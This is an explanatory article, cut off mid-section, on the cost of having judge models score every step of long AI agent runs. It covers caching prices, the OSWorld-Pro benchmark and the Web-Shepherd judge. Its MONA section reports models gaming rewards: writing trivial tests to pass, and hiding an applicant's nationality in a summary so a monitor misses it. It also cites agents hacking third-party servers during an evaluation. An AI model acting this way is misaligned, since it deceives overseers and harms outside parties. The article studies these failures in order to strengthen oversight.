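# The cost of judging every step of long AI agent runs, and ways to reduce it

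## Why judging every step is expensive

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking an action, such as running a command, clicking a button or querying a database, then reading the result and choosing its next action. An action and the observation that follows it make up a step, and the record of the task and every step in order is a trajectory. Trajectories can be long. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected runs of agents operating a desktop computer that averaged 55 steps, with the longest at 149. They then tested agents with a limit of 250 steps.

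Developers usually grade a run by its final result, such as whether the spreadsheet shows the right total or the code passes its tests. A step judge is a model that scores or approves a single step instead. Some developers prompt a frontier judge, one of the strongest general language models available, to do this. Others train a process reward model to score each step. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the process reward model with an outcome reward model, which takes a whole run and predicts whether the agent did what the instruction asked.

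Judging every step is expensive partly because a step rarely makes sense by itself. Whether an agent should delete a folder, for example, depends on what the user asked for and what the agent found in that folder forty steps earlier. So for each step, the judge also has to read the record of the run so far, which keeps getting longer.

### What a score at the end leaves out

On a desktop task with nine parts, an outcome test gives zero both to an agent that fails at the first part and to one that fails at the ninth. Wang and colleagues built their benchmark partly to tell such runs apart. A run that ends well can also contain many bad steps, which an outcome test doesn't detect.

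Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, give some idea of how much. They had experts label 8,509 steps in 1,000 trajectories of agents that use tools such as search engines and customer-service systems. A step got +1 if it was correct and moved the task forward, 0 if it was reasonable but changed little, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. Once an agent had made an error, every later step that depended on the error also got −1, until the agent corrected itself or moved on to something unrelated. In failed runs on one set of tasks, which tests sequences of tool calls, 64% of the steps were nonetheless correct. In successful runs on another, where agents answer questions by searching Wikipedia, 14% were wrong. Anyone who copied the final verdict onto all the steps would mislabel a great many of them. (The experts were not unanimous either: two people labelling the same step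 independently disagreed about one time in nine.)

Finding an error afterwards doesn't help if the agent has already sent an email. Fan and colleagues point out that a model doing mathematics can usually go back and fix a wrong line, whereas a tool call may permanently delete a file. This is a reason to judge an action before it runs and block it if necessary.

Step scores are also useful in training. In reinforcement learning, a developer lets an agent attempt tasks, rewards it, and adjusts it so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. If the only reward comes after 200 actions, it gives very little information about which of them led to it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and scoring each step is one way to address it. Step scores also help a developer choose the best of several finished attempts at the same task.

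People can judge each step, but Wang and colleagues' annotators needed 5 to 20 hours per task, so in practice the judge is nearly always a model.

### During the run or after it

A judge that works during the run can use only the record up to the step it is judging, which is called prefix judging. If it has to approve an action before the agent carries it out, that record does not yet include the observation that completes the step.

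After the run, a developer can still have the judge work from prefixes, with one call per step and everything later cut off. The alternative is hindsight judging, where the judge sees the whole finished trajectory and labels all the steps together. In Fan and colleagues' benchmark, which uses hindsight judging, the model under test receives the complete trajectory and must label every step.

Hindsight judging gives the judge better information for locating errors. Suppose an agent opens a menu, finds nothing, and opens a submenu. It may be impossible to tell from the steps so far whether the option it is looking for exists, but three steps later the answer is clear. Hindsight judging also takes far less compute, since the judge reads the trajectory only once. It can't block a harmful action, because the action has already happened. It may not be ideal for training either, despite these advantages,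 for reasons discussed next.

### MONA: why the reward may have to come from a forecast

In the Google DeepMind paper *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) start from reward hacking, where an agent collects a high reward by doing something its designers would not want if they understood it. A single action can be enough, but they worry more about hacks that need at least two steps, neither sufficient alone. Early steps can then spoil the evaluation of later ones, and the agent may arrive at a plan that no human overseer understands well enough to object to.

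Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans. In a situation x it pushes the agent toward the action a with the highest value of

reward(x, a) + expected sum of all later rewards.

The second term pays the agent for setting something up at step 12 that comes good at step 90, whether or not anybody can see what it is up to. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes that term and puts an overseer's forecast in its place:

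reward(x, a) + approval(x, a).

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much an action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The optimization is "myopic", or short-sighted, and any foresight the agent acquires comes from the overseer. The agent can still learn long plans, as long as each step looks useful to the overseer when the agent takes it.

Small experiments show the difference quite clearly. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote the program, with a reward for passing its own tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were correct but trivial. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With the same rewards for each step, MONA produced better programs despite a lower measured reward. In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove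 the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based on the rewritten text. The researchers had deliberately made nationality informative in the data. Under ordinary training, but not under MONA, the model learned to convey nationality through the wording of the rewritten text without a monitor detecting it.

The most relevant result for the cost of judging comes from a variation on the loan task in which nobody rated the summary. Instead, a frozen model finished the episode, and the quality of its loan decision served as the approval. Although the optimization was still myopic, the agent again learned the hack of conveying nationality through the summary's sentiment, and the frozen model's decisions followed that sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval must depend on whether the action seems good to the overseer, not on what it went on to cause.

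A developer who wants MONA's protection therefore cannot save on judging by running the task to the end, taking one outcome score and spreading it back over 200 steps. Nor can they estimate a step's worth by playing out the rest of the task many times from that point, which is a common way to get step labels without a judge. Hindsight judging is suspect for the same reason, because a judge that is shown the finished trajectory already has the outcome, even if it is told to write a forecast. The remaining option is prefix judging, which scores one action at a time using the trajectory up to that action. Strictly speaking, the judge should not be shown the observation that follows the action.

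Several methods could count as forecasting, and the MONA paper ranks them roughly by safety. An overseer could approve an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally, which is very safe but rather restrictive. The overseer could also predict how useful the action will be if the agent carries on from there. According to the paper, this will probably be the right choice in many cases. In the least safe option, the overseer plays out the whole trajectory in the real environment and computes what ordinary reinforcement learning would have computed, which removes MONA's benefit.

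The size of a step can also vary. Larger steps mean fewer judgments, but MONA does not protect against a hack that fits inside one step. The MONA paper therefore calls for steps that the overseer can evaluate accurately and that are smaller, by a safe margin, than any step in which the agent could do unacceptable damage.

The MONA paper's language-model experiments had two steps per episode, and its longer experiments took place in a toy grid world, so the paper does not show what 200 judgments of a real agent would cost. MONA also leaves the agent with an incentive to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is. It reduces performance too, because an overseer will not approve a brilliant move without seeing why it is good. The paper advised against training the systems of January 2025 this way, on the grounds that their risks were still limited and that better monitoring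 should come first. That advice depended on what agents could do at the time. Wang and colleagues, writing in 2026, cite an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked third-party servers during an evaluation. The case for having affordable step judgments available has probably become stronger since the MONA paper came out.

### What the reading costs

Language models charge by the token, a piece of text about four characters long. Take a trajectory of N steps with L tokens in each, and a fixed prompt of s tokens that holds the task and the grading instructions. To judge step 1, the judge reads s + L tokens. For step 2 it reads s + 2L, since it needs step 1 again. For step k it reads s + kL. Adding up the N calls:

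N·s + L·(1 + 2 + … + N) = N·s + L·N(N+1)/2

The N(N+1)/2 term is about half of N squared, so if the agent takes twice as many steps, the judge reads about four times as many tokens. Reading the finished trajectory once takes s + N·L tokens, which only about doubles.

An invented example, the reference trajectory, will serve for comparing schemes. It has N = 200 steps of L = 1,500 tokens, and a prompt of s = 1,000. Then:

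- Separate calls read 200 × 1,000 + 1,500 × 20,100 = 30,350,000 tokens.
- One reading of the whole takes 1,000 + 200 × 1,500 = 301,000 tokens.

So judging each step in a separate call uses about a hundred times as many input tokens as reading the whole run once. At an illustrative price of $4 per million input tokens, the separate calls cost $121.40 and the single reading costs $1.20.

The example's step length is, if anything, modest. Wang and colleagues' judge processed 144,566 tokens for an average task, or about 2,600 per step, but each step included a screenshot, which a text-only agent would not have. The example also assumes that all steps are equally long and that the judge reads the whole record uncut. A judge that rules before the action runs must do without the last observation, but leaving it out saves less than one percent.

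A long run can also exceed the judge model's input limit. GPT-6 Astra accepts at most 922,000 input tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation, which is enough for 614 steps at 1,500 tokens each. Past that point, both prefix judging and a single reading of the whole run require cutting part of the record.

### Prompt caching

Almost everything the judge reads in those 200 calls is text it has read before. Call 120 begins with the same text as call 119 and adds one step. With prompt caching, providers store the results of processing this repeated text and charge less per token to reuse them.

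The discount applies only to an unbroken stretch from the start of the prompt. Anthropic's *Prompt Caching (beta)*, an early description of the feature, describes this stretch as ending at a point that the developer marks. A judge's prompt therefore has to begin with the instructions and the record, kept identical from call to call, and end with anything that changes, such as the number of the step in question. A developer who shortens or summarises old steps to save tokens changes the early part of the prompt and loses the discount on everything after the change.

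Suppose cached text costs a tenth of the normal price and storing it costs nothing extra. In the reference trajectory, the 301,000 distinct tokens cost $1.20 at full price. The other 30,049,000 tokens are repeats, which cost $12.02 at $0.40 per million. The total is about $13.20 instead of $121.40.

That is a large saving, but the cost still grows quadratically with the number of steps, because caching cuts the price of rereading old text to a tenth without reducing how much is reread. Once a run passes about twenty steps, rereading old text costs more than reading the new text, even at the discount. A run of 400 steps would cost about $50.40 with caching, nearly four times as much as the run of 200.

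Actual prices differ from the illustrative ones. As of early October 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens, with cached text at a twentieth of that. Writing text to a five-minute cache costs a quarter more than the input price. On the more expensive Claude Fable 5.1, cached text costs a fortieth of the input price. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Sol at almost the illustrative rates, under a promotion that runs until at least 21 November 2026, but charges $5 per million tokens for cache writes, which would add 30 cents to the reference trajectory. OpenAI also charges more for long prompts. On GPT-6 Astra, input and cache prices double for the whole request when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. A single reading of the reference trajectory exceeds that length, and so do the last twenty of the 200 separate calls. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying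 AI models in Agent Platform* lists Gemini 4 Argon at $4 per million input tokens from 1 December 2026, with cached text at a twentieth of that and no charge for cache writes.

The reference trajectory comes out as follows under these prices, counting input only:

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Cache write | Cache read | 200 calls, no caching | 200 calls, cached | One reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
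| Illustrative | $4 | no extra charge | $0.40 | $121.40 | $13.22 | $1.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $5 | $0.20 | $121.40 | $7.51 | $1.20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (from 1 December 2026) | $4 | no extra charge | $0.20 | $121.40 | $7.21 | $1.20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $12.50 | $0.25 | $303.50 | $11.27 | $3.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10, or $20 for long prompts | $12.50 or $25 | $1 or $2 | $360.85 | $39.89 | $6.02 |

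Separate calls process a hundred times as much text as a single reading, but with good caching they cost only about four to eleven times as much. The price of cached tokens also affects the total more than the price of new tokens does. Fable 5.1 costs two and a half times as much as Opus 5.5 per new token, but only one and a half times as much for this job.

Caching saves less when the cache expires between steps. If the agent spends six minutes running a test suite, the five-minute cache expires, and the judge's next call has to store the record again. Halfway through the reference trajectory, this costs about 75 cents on Opus 5.5, compared with 3 cents to read the same text from the cache. Anthropic also offers a one-hour cache at twice the input price for writing, which would bring the total for the whole trajectory to $8.42. Google's Gemini API charges for storing cached text as well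 as reading it. Storage for Gemini 3.8 Flash costs $0.50 per million tokens per hour until the end of 2026, or about 15 cents an hour for the reference trajectory at its full length.

### Written reasoning and waiting

The costs above cover only what the judge reads. Judges tend to do better when they reason in writing before they give a verdict, and on most of the models above, an output token costs five times as much as a new input token. At $20 per million output tokens, a judge that writes 100 tokens per step adds 40 cents to the cost of the reference trajectory. One that writes 2,000 tokens per step adds $8, which is more than the total cost of cached reading on Opus 5.5. The reasoning setting can change this cost considerably. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote nearly six times as much at its highest setting as it did with reasoning switched off. Output cost grows in proportion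 to the number of steps, not to its square, but caching doesn't reduce it. Decision models, which return a choice or a probability instead of written text, avoid most of it.

When the judge has to approve each action before it runs, the agent also has to wait. Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude* reports that, at the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, users with a 100,000-token prompt waited 11.5 seconds for the first token of the answer, or 2.4 seconds if the prompt was cached. Today's models will have different numbers, so these only give a sense of scale. Over 200 steps, the waits add up to 38 minutes without caching and 8 minutes with it, and the average prompt in the reference trajectory is 50% longer. Writing 500 tokens of reasoning per step, at an assumed 100 tokens a second, would add about 17 minutes over the run.

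Judging after the run removes the wait and makes some discounts available. Anthropic charges half price for requests that don't need an immediate response, and this discount combines with the one for caching. A developer with a finished trajectory can also send all 200 prefixes at once, since no verdict has to wait for another. But simultaneous calls can't use a cache that none of them has filled yet, so sending them together may forfeit most of the caching discount.

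### Many runs, many candidates

Spending $13 or $7 to examine one important run is tolerable, but training needs a great many runs. Suppose a developer gives an agent 1,000 tasks and lets it attempt each one eight times so that the training procedure can compare the attempts. If all 8,000 trajectories resemble the reference trajectory, judging every step with a frontier judge at the illustrative price costs about $971,000 without caching and $106,000 with it. That covers a single pass through the tasks, excluding the judge's output. Reading each trajectory only once would cost about $9,600, but MONA rules out that option, at least when the judge sees how each run ended.

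Search multiplies the judge calls within a run, because the agent proposes several candidate actions at each step for the judge to choose from. Xi and colleagues use beam search, which extends each of several partial trajectories with several candidate actions, scores every candidate and keeps the best. Their widest setting keeps eight partial trajectories and tries eight actions on each, so the judge scores 64 candidates at each step. They trained their own process reward model to do the scoring and did not pay frontier prices. With a frontier judge, a search that wide over 200 steps of the reference kind would cost about $850 per task with caching and $7,800 without.

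## OSWorld-Pro: judging all steps in one call

The cheapest method priced so far uses a single call, in which the judge reads the finished trajectory and labels every step. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA tried it on OSWorld-Pro, the desktop benchmark they published in September 2026. The benchmark has 305 tasks, such as producing a quarterly business review made up of a spreadsheet, a written report and slides. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, split each task into subgoals that have to happen in order, and people corrected the lists. This produced 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task.

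Annotators then went through recorded runs, which averaged 55.1 steps, and labeled each step with the subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible in the environment, whether the step made progress on it, and whether the step completed it. If the subgoal is to add a slide at the end of a presentation, a click on "New Slide" targets it, makes progress if a slide appears, and completes it if the slide is in the right place. A step can't be labeled as making progress on an infeasible subgoal or completing it. The benchmark has 67,264 labels, four for each of about 16,800 steps.

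The labels took more than 5,000 hours of work, or about 18 minutes per step. A reviewer labelled each run before seeing the annotator's answers. The two agreed closely. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.987 on the targeted subgoal, 0.940 on completion, 0.869 on progress and 0.847 on feasibility.

### Three designs for the judge

Wang and colleagues began with a brute-force design. Each call contained one screenshot, the agent's reasoning and action at that step, and a yes-or-no question about one subgoal, such as whether the agent was targeting it. If it was, further calls covered feasibility, progress and completion. With k steps and m subgoals, the number of calls grows in proportion to k × m. Just finding out which subgoals the steps target takes about 500 calls for an average run and about 155,000 for the whole benchmark.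 These calls can run in parallel, but each one includes only a single step, so the judge lacks context such as the agent having just finished subgoal 3 and presumably moved on to subgoal 4.

Their next design added memory. It used one call per step, or O(k), which cut the average run to about 55 rounds of judging. Each call listed all the subgoals and the ones the judge had assigned to every earlier step, so the calls had to run in sequence. The prompt required each step to either continue with the previous step's subgoal or move on to the next one. This rule can make a mistake permanent, because a judge that moves on to subgoal 5 too early is not allowed to go back to subgoal 4.

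In the final design, one call contains the whole trajectory, with the reasoning, action and screenshot for each step in order, followed by the list of subgoals and the ordering rule. The judge returns one structured entry per step with all four answers. Each run needs one call regardless of its length, which is O(1), so the benchmark needs 305 calls. The judge can see step 31 before labelling step 30, but it still writes its answers in order and has to keep each one consistent with those before it.

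The O( ) figures count calls, and the saving in tokens is rather different. Neither earlier design reread the whole record on each call, but the brute-force design sends each screenshot at least nine times, or about 1.3 million tokens for an average run, compared with 144,566 for the single call. The memory design needs to send each screenshot only once to find the targeted subgoal, so replacing it with a single call mostly reduces waiting time and gives the judge more context.

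Judging all steps in one call saves more when compared with prefix judging with the full record, which Wang and colleagues didn't try. On a run of average length, that would take 55 calls, which would read about 4 million tokens in total. At the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three OpenAI models they tested, those calls would cost about $16 without caching and $2.30 with it. The single call costs 58 cents. As usual with hindsight judging, the developer can't block an action, and the judge knows how the run ended.

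### Fitting a run into one request

A single request can contain hundreds of screenshots and take up 500 MB. Wang and colleagues got such requests to work only with the GPT-5.6 family. Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors about request size, image count or context length.

The published limits help explain this. OpenAI accepts up to 512 MB and 1,500 images in one request, so the largest runs only just fit. As of October 2025, Anthropic's documentation allowed 100 images and 32 MB, and about a dozen screenshots of that size would reach the 32 MB limit. Anthropic may have raised these limits since. A text-only agent avoids the problem because even a very long text record is only a few megabytes.

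Screenshots also make up about 93% of the judge's input tokens per step. OpenAI's models divide an image into squares of 32 by 32 pixels and count each square as 1.2 tokens, so a screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels takes 60 × 34 = 2,040 squares, or 2,448 tokens. At the "low" detail setting, the same screenshot would shrink to 512 by 288 pixels and use 173 tokens. The judge would be far cheaper, but small text in menus and dialog boxes would probably become unreadable, and OpenAI recommends the original resolution for computer use.

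### Agreement and price

Wang and colleagues score the judges by macro-F1. For each answer, F1 combines how often the judge is right when it gives that answer with how many of the steps that deserve that answer get it. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no", so a judge can't do well by always giving the more common answer. For example, people marked about 85% of steps as feasible, and a judge that always answered "feasible" would score about 46 out of 100.

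The table shows a selection of their results. Every judge read the same input. The last column divides the total cost by 305.

| Judge and reasoning setting | Target | Feasible | Progress | Complete | Mean | Tokens written per run | Total cost | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human | 98.4 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 97.6 | 95.4 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 97.0 | 61.9 | 74.7 | 94.3 | 82.0 | 12,004 | $249.60 | $0.82 |
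| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 96.8 | 64.1 | 68.1 | 91.3 | 80.1 | 3,631 | $198.52 | $0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, none | 94.5 | 67.5 | 69.5 | 67.8 | 74.8 | 2,069 | $188.99 | $0.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, max | 97.6 | 62.0 | 69.2 | 94.8 | 80.9 | 18,266 | $155.04 | $0.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low | 94.9 | 66.0 | 61.3 | 80.0 | 75.6 | 2,609 | $97.74 | $0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, none | 93.3 | 65.2 | 67.6 | 82.8 | 77.2 | 1,961 | $95.36 | $0.31 |
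| GPT-5.6 Luna, max | 97.7 | 58.9 | 52.8 | 93.3 | 75.7 | 18,111 | $15.45 | $0.05 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, medium | 95.6 | 57.3 | 47.6 | 84.6 | 71.3 | 2,942 | $9.90 | $0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, none | 90.4 | 58.9 | 53.6 | 81.2 | 71.0 | 1,932 | $9.53 | $0.03 |

At its highest setting, Sol costs about 1.5 cents per step, compared with 18 minutes of human work. Judging a full run costs 82 cents, which is little compared with the cost of running some agents but not others. When Wang and colleagues ran these models as agents on the benchmark, a run cost $9.56 with Sol and $0.51 with Luna. Judging a Luna run with Sol would therefore cost more than the run itself.

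Sol comes close to human agreement on the targeted subgoal and on completion, but not on progress (74.7 against 94.1) or feasibility (61.9 against 91.6). Wang and colleagues suspect that these last two labels are more subjective. For example, if a step adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug, a judge could defend either answer on progress. Subjectivity is probably part of the explanation, but a second person facing the same ambiguity still scored above 90 on both labels.

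The completion score of 94.3 also slightly overstates Sol's accuracy, because Wang and colleagues count only the steps on which Sol had already identified the subgoal, its feasibility and the progress correctly. On another of their measures, which doesn't have this filter, Sol correctly judged whether the agent had completed the subgoal by the end of the run for 94.1% of subgoals, compared with 95.6% for a second human.

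The single call works well for identifying which milestones an agent reached. But only about one step in ten completes a subgoal, and for the other nine a developer who wants step scores has to rely on the progress label. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the goal. A judge with mediocre progress labels would probably still detect a stretch that long. It would be much less reliable at determining whether an individual step, such as step 37, helped, and a training reward depends on that. Wang and colleagues leave the use of these labels as a training signal to future work.

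### A larger model or more reasoning

Terra at its highest reasoning setting scores slightly better than Sol at medium (80.9 against 80.1) and costs 22% less. Luna at its highest setting matches Terra at low for about a sixth of the price. More reasoning improves these judges at little extra cost because most of the money goes to reading the input. Sol's input alone costs 58 cents per run, which is more than Terra's total cost at any setting.

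This depends on how long the steps are. Terra at max writes about 330 tokens per step, and Sol at medium writes about 66. At OpenAI's *Flagship models* prices, Terra costs $2 per million tokens read and $12 per million written, while Sol costs $4 and $20. If L is the number of tokens in a step, Terra is cheaper when

2L + 12 × 331.5 < 4L + 20 × 65.9

which works out to L greater than about 1,330. The screenshots in OSWorld-Pro put its steps well above that, at about 2,600 tokens. The reference trajectory, at 1,500, is only just above it. For an agent that runs short commands and gets short replies, Sol at medium would be the cheaper judge, provided that both models wrote about as much per step as they did here.

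Judges with similar averages can also differ on individual labels. Luna at max and Terra at low have nearly the same mean, but Luna is 13 points better on completion and 8.5 points worse on progress. More reasoning doesn't help Luna with progress, where it scores 53.6 with reasoning off and 52.8 at max. Someone who wants to know which subgoals an agent completed can save a lot of money with Luna. Sol at max is the best judge tested for progress, but it is still 19 points short of a human.

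More reasoning makes Sol worse at judging whether the agent can still succeed. It called 9.7% of steps infeasible with reasoning off and 5.1% at the maximum setting, while the human figure was 15.3%. A little reasoning can also be worse than none, as it was for Terra. Wang and colleagues suggest that a low setting may cut the model's reasoning short. They ran each judge only once, and repeated runs in early tests differed by up to 0.6 points, so the smallest gaps in the table may be noise.

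Simpler judging tasks may not need the extra reasoning. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges on an accuracy-classification task scored 96.5% at the default reasoning setting and 96.4% at the low setting. On the ambiguous items, most of the judges' errors remained at both settings.

### Does one long prompt lower accuracy?

Wang and colleagues don't report how accurate their two earlier designs were, so it is hard to tell whether the weak progress labels come from judging every step in one call. Sol at max wrote about 12,000 tokens per run, of which roughly 2,000 were the answers. That leaves about 180 tokens of reasoning per step, and a separate call for each step might use more. A comparison with cached prefix judging on 50 of the runs could settle this for roughly $150 in input costs on Sol.

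*Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) had eight models label 3,962 tweets on four variables, with between 1 and 1,000 tweets per prompt. For most models, accuracy held steady up to 100 tweets per prompt. It fell when the researchers asked about many more variables at once, but not when they added filler text of the same length. If judging agent steps works similarly, asking four questions about each of 55 steps in one call looks reasonable.

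However, overall accuracy can hide many changes in individual verdicts. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) gave small open models the same 2,000 items per task several times, shuffled into different batches of 25. On two of the three tasks, flagging harmful comments and grading short answers, reshuffling changed 11–22% of decisions. Renaming the items or rewording the instructions changed far fewer. A standard measure of agreement with human labels barely moved, because changes in one direction largely cancelled those in the other.

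They also explain why a small influence from the rest of the batch can change so many verdicts. Suppose the judge has a hidden score for each item and says "yes" above some threshold. If the batch accounts for a small share D of the variation in these scores, and the threshold is at the median, the share of decisions that differ between two batches is about

√(2D) / π

About 4.5% of decisions change when D is 1%, and about 14% change when D is 10%. Because this share grows with the square root of D, even a slight influence matters for items near the threshold. In an agent's run, those are likely to be the steps whose progress is debatable.

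A trajectory has a fixed order, so nobody would shuffle it, and the judge should often use other steps as evidence. But another of Xie and Alanwar's findings would apply to trajectories. When they replaced the verdicts a model had already written in a batch with verdicts from another batch, 7–23% of its later decisions changed. A judge labelling 55 steps in one answer could be influenced by its earlier labels in the same way, and OSWorld-Pro's ordering rule deliberately ties each label to the previous one. Larger models were more consistent, and those with 14 to 32 billion parameters changed 6–15% of their decisions after a new shuffle. All of them are much weaker than Sol, so the effect may be smaller still for Sol. On star ratings for reviews, an easy task, only 3–4% of decisions changed.

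The evidence closest to agent runs is less encouraging. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked judges whether coding agents had met specific requirements, such as following a project's rules, in trajectories averaging 49,400 tokens. When a call contained four or five requirements instead of one, all six judges became less accurate, often by more than ten points. On research reports of about 7,100 tokens, the effect was small, and accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to evidence being scattered across a long record. Step labels should be less affected, because most of the evidence about a step is in or near that step. Feasibility is an exception, since it can depend on something the agent discovers much later.

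Combining judgments in one call may hurt smaller judges more. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), judging several criteria together reduced accuracy in seven of eight settings and made a 3-billion-parameter judge more likely to approve. The effects on a 20-billion-parameter model were smaller. This is a reason to be cautious about using both a single call and a very small judge to cut costs.

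Other researchers have compared reading a whole run at once with going through it step by step, usually to find the error that made the run fail. Their results conflict:

- In *TrajAudit* (2026), which covers failed runs by coding agents, a judge that saw everything at once gave a correct explanation of the failure in 42.4% of cases, against 14.7% for a judge that went step by step.
- In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), going step by step was best at naming the exact step. Reading everything at once was best when an answer within two steps of the error counted as correct, though it managed this in only about 20% of cases. The models behind these figures are now old.
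- *AgentRx* (2026) describes a method that writes down constraints a run should satisfy and looks for violations. On one set of long runs, writing the constraints step by step reduced the average distance from the true error to 12.4 steps, from 22.5 when the method wrote them all at once.

One way to reconcile these is that a judge needs the whole record to identify why a run failed but tends to get exact positions wrong in a long one. A single call would then be better at deciding whether the agent completed a subgoal than at identifying which of forty similar clicks contributed to it. Sol's results fit this explanation but don't prove that the single call caused them.

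Screenshots may make long prompts even harder to judge. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) argues that too many images in one context make it hard for the judge to find the relevant ones. Its verifier scores every screenshot for relevance to every criterion and keeps only the best few for each, which brings back something like the k·m comparisons that Wang and colleagues were trying to avoid. The judge in *OpenComputer* (2026) reads the text of the run first and then opens the screenshots it predicts will be relevant. Some of the information it needed was not visible on the screen, and it agreed with human verdicts on 95 of 120 tasks, while a hand-written program that inspected the application's state agreed on 113.

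### The reference trajectory in one call

The reference trajectory has 301,000 tokens, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* page lists double the input price and one and a half times the output price for prompts over 272,000. Reading it once therefore costs $2.41 instead of $1.20. If Sol writes as much per step as it did at its highest setting on OSWorld-Pro, the output adds $1.31, for a total of $3.72. The 200 cached prefix calls would cost about $16 on Sol for the input alone. Luna at its highest setting would do the single call for about 24 cents. Cutting a tenth of the record would bring the prompt back under the limit and roughly halve the cost of reading it. (Wang and colleagues used the lower prices throughout, so they understate the cost of their longest runs, which cross the limit at about 104 steps.)

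OpenAI has since released cheaper successors, including GPT-6 Sol, which is half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. Using it would cut the $3.72 to $1.86 if it wrote the same amount, but Wang and colleagues didn't test it as a judge.

A developer who distrusts 200 verdicts in one answer can also ask for fewer per call. Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one per prompt and using a cached prefix to recover most of the cost. *MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark for computer-use agents, similarly uses one call per criterion, with the full trajectory in each. For step labels, every call after the first could reuse the cached record. At the illustrative prices of $4 and $0.40 per million tokens, eight calls covering 25 steps each would cost $2.05 in input. Two hundred calls covering one step each would cost about $25, more than cached prefix judging, because each call rereads the whole run instead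 of only the part before the step.

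## Web-Shepherd: a small trained judge for web navigation

A developer can also keep a separate call for every step but make each call cheap by replacing the frontier judge with a small model trained only to judge steps. Training the small model on a larger model's judgments is called distillation. The developer pays for labels and training once, and each judgment afterwards can cost a fraction of a cent.

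Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained Web-Shepherd, a small judge for agents that navigate websites. These agents see each page as a text outline of its links, buttons and input boxes, and act by clicking, scrolling and typing. Chae and colleagues estimate that a tree search with GPT-4o over the 812 tasks of WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, costs about $14,000, or roughly $17 per task. Comparing finished attempts isn't always possible either, because an agent that tries eight times to book a flight may buy eight tickets. Their judge therefore scores proposed actions before the agent carries one out. This is prefix judging, and it meets MONA's requirement that the judge not see the observation that follows the action.

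### Who supplied the labels

The training data, the WebPRM Collection, has about 40,000 step-level items. Annotators wrote tasks for 50 real websites and then did the tasks themselves in a browser that recorded every action. Project managers threw out 15% of the work, which left 851 tasks with 9,473 "chosen" actions. Language models generated other actions at the same steps, and the dataset includes 30,960 of these as "rejected" actions.

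| Part of the data | Source |
|---|---|
| Tasks and chosen actions | People |
| Reasoning attached to each chosen action | Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, which also saw the page that resulted |
| Checklists for the 851 tasks | GPT-4o, working from the task and the person's run |
| About 2,700 further checklists | Mostly GPT-4o, for tasks from another dataset or tasks a model invented |
| Rejected actions | Proposals from GPT-4o-mini and small Qwen models |
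| Decision that a proposal was wrong | Written rules, with GPT-4o checking messages to the user |
| Written feedback and a verdict on each checklist item | Not stated |

The rules compare each proposal with what the person did. Clicking an unrelated link counts as wrong, but clicking a search box when the person typed straight into it doesn't. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that the rules let some mistakes through. A "rejected" label means only that an action differed from one person's choice and the rules didn't allow for the difference.

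Web-Shepherd is only partly a distilled judge. It learned from people which actions are better, while GPT-4o supplied the checklists it uses to measure progress. A model probably produced the written feedback and verdicts in its training data. If that model was given the person's chosen action, it had the correct answer, which an ordinary judge lacks. This would help explain why Web-Shepherd outperformed GPT-4o by a wide margin.

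### Scoring an action against a checklist

Before the run starts, Web-Shepherd writes a checklist of usually three to five items, based on the instruction and the starting URL. If the task is to find the warranty period of a particular MacBook, the items are to search for the product, open its page, and find the warranty details. The items are deliberately coarse. For example, setting several filters counts as one item, so the agent can set them in any order.

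For each proposed action, the judge reads the instruction, the history of the run, the current page, the checklist, and the agent's reasoning and action. It writes a paragraph of feedback and then marks each item "Yes", "In Progress" or "No". An item also gets "Yes" if the agent completed it earlier. With L items on the list, the score is

score = (1/L) × sum over the items of [P(Yes) + 0.5 × P(In Progress)]

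where P is the probability the model gives to each word at the point where it writes the verdict. Suppose there are three items. The model gives the first a 95% chance of "Yes" and 3% of "In Progress", the second 10% and 60%, and the third 1% and 5%. The items contribute 0.965, 0.40 and 0.035, and the action scores about 0.47. Web-Shepherd does this five times with some randomness in the feedback and averages the results.

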